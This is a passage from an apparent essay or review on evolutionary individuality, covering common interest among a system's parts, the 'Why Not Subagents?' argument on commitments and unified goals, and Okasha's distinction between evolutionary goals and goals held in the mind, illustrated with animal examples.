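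*Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* starts from common interest instead. The parts of a system have a common interest if anything that raises the inclusive fitness of some also raises that of the others, though perhaps by a different amount. They have it by necessity if they can't leave the system, and by contingency if they can. A nerve cell in a cat can't join another cat or live alone. The gut bacterium *Bacteroides fragilis* can't multiply outside a host, but it can survive in air for two or three days and so move to another animal.

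The bacterium shows why the ability to leave matters. It helps a mouse's immune system to mature, and if a predator kills the mouse, both lose. But if the gut wall is damaged, the bacterium can spread through the body and cause a dangerous infection. Normally that would be bad for the bacterium too. The paper describes a hypothetical exception, a crowded population where the bacterium could quickly reach many new hosts and might benefit from harming the old one. It concludes that if an agent has to be something lasting, only common interest by necessity is enough.

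That conclusion doesn't follow just from the parts being unable to leave. According to the paper, such parts can succeed only if the whole does. But they can still compete over what the whole produces. Mitochondria can't leave a plant, yet they can gain from making it male-sterile. The paper's other condition, that the parts' fitness always moves in the same direction, does rule out such competition, but a biologist has to check it separately for each option. A biologist who knows that a predator's attack harms both the mouse and the bacterium still doesn't know what either would gain from a damaged gut.

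Parts that were unable to leave a whole can also become able to. Cells normally stay in a mammal's body, but a cancer of Tasmanian devils spreads between animals when they bite each other. Its cells no longer depend on the reproduction of the body they started in. Patten's *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality* describes work on whether internal conflicts can break up collective individuals altogether.

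### From agreement to one goal

Restricting two people's options can make them rank those options the same way. In an example from the post *Why Not Subagents?*, two friends, John and David, are choosing a pizza together. Both like sausage best and cheese least. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If the restaurant runs out of anchovies, they rank everything left in the same order. Their tastes haven't changed, but we could treat them as one customer for that menu.

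Having one goal is a stronger condition than never acting without one another's consent, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose A and B, the two parts in the earlier game, change what they do only if at least one gains and neither loses. If each now gets 3, they will both accept a plan that gives A 6 and B 4, or one that gives A 4 and B 6. Once they have adopted either plan, the part that would get less under the other plan will refuse to switch.

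A and B never struggle. They accept only changes that leave one of them better off and the other no worse off, so nobody can lead them through a series of changes that brings them back to where they started with less than they had. An observer might conclude that the pair has a single goal and considers the two plans equally good.

A third plan, which gives A 4.5 and B 6.5, shows that the pair does not consider the first two equally good. Both A and B prefer it to the plan that gives A 4 and B 6. If the pair considered the first two plans equally good, it should also prefer the third plan to the one that gives A 6 and B 4. But A refuses that change because it would lose 1.5. No single ranking of outcomes fits the pair's choices, and the plan it ends up with depends on the plan it started with.

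*Why Not Subagents?* argues that such systems tend to make contracts or commitments that give them a complete ranking after all. Suppose A and B each have 5 and expect to be offered a switch that would give one of them 9 and the other 4, with each equally likely to get the 9. If they wait to decide until the offer comes, the one that would get 4 refuses, and both stay at 5. If they commit in advance to accept, each can expect 6.5, and from then on they act as if they were maximizing their total.

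The argument gives a good reason to expect parties that can make binding promises to become more like a single agent. Genes and bees can't make promises, but a restriction that leaves shares to chance, such as fair meiosis, can have the same effect, because which offspring each allele will be in isn't settled in advance. Selection has to produce the restriction, though, and something has to maintain it, since the party that draws the smaller share would do better to back out. The absence of struggle doesn't show that such a restriction has evolved or is being maintained.

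### From one goal to a mind

If a colony or an organism passes every test and its traits all serve its fitness, it has a goal in the evolutionary sense, but this doesn't imply that it wants anything. Okasha distinguishes this sense from two others. In one, a process has a goal if it reliably reaches some endpoint despite disturbances, as when a body keeps its water content steady. In the other, an animal has a goal if it represents an outcome in its mind and acts to bring it about.

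Evidence about genes, relatedness and policing bears on goals in the evolutionary sense. Researchers have to study how an animal behaves when circumstances change to find out whether it has goals in its mind. In one test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and researchers then use conditioning to make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. A stricter criterion is that the animal can learn that a different action now produces the food. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who proposed both criteria, argues that rats meet them, though Okasha considers the second too demanding.

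Clever-looking behaviour isn't enough to show that an animal has a goal. *Portia* spiders hunt by taking detours around obstacles, even when they lose sight of their prey, and they seem to study the route before setting out. Experiments have shown that the spider simply follows a rule based on whether it can see horizontal lines. But piping plovers that pretend to have a broken wing adjust the act to a predator's position and movements. The biologist Carolyn Ristau argues that they really do want to lead the predator away from their young.

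Even when an animal steers towards something, that may not be what the behaviour evolved to achieve. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light. Selection probably favoured this because it helps them avoid predators, which they don't need to detect.

Evolutionary unity and minds can also occur separately. A cactus's traits, including its protective spines, may all serve its fitness, but it has no nervous system. Humans have imprinted genes whose interests conflict, yet they still have goals in the ordinary sense. The biologist Robert Trivers has suggested that such genes give each of us a maternal and a paternal self, which often conflict. Okasha calls this idea interesting but speculative, and his account of unity of purpose does not depend on it. His account also does not cover whether a bee or a colony feels anything.
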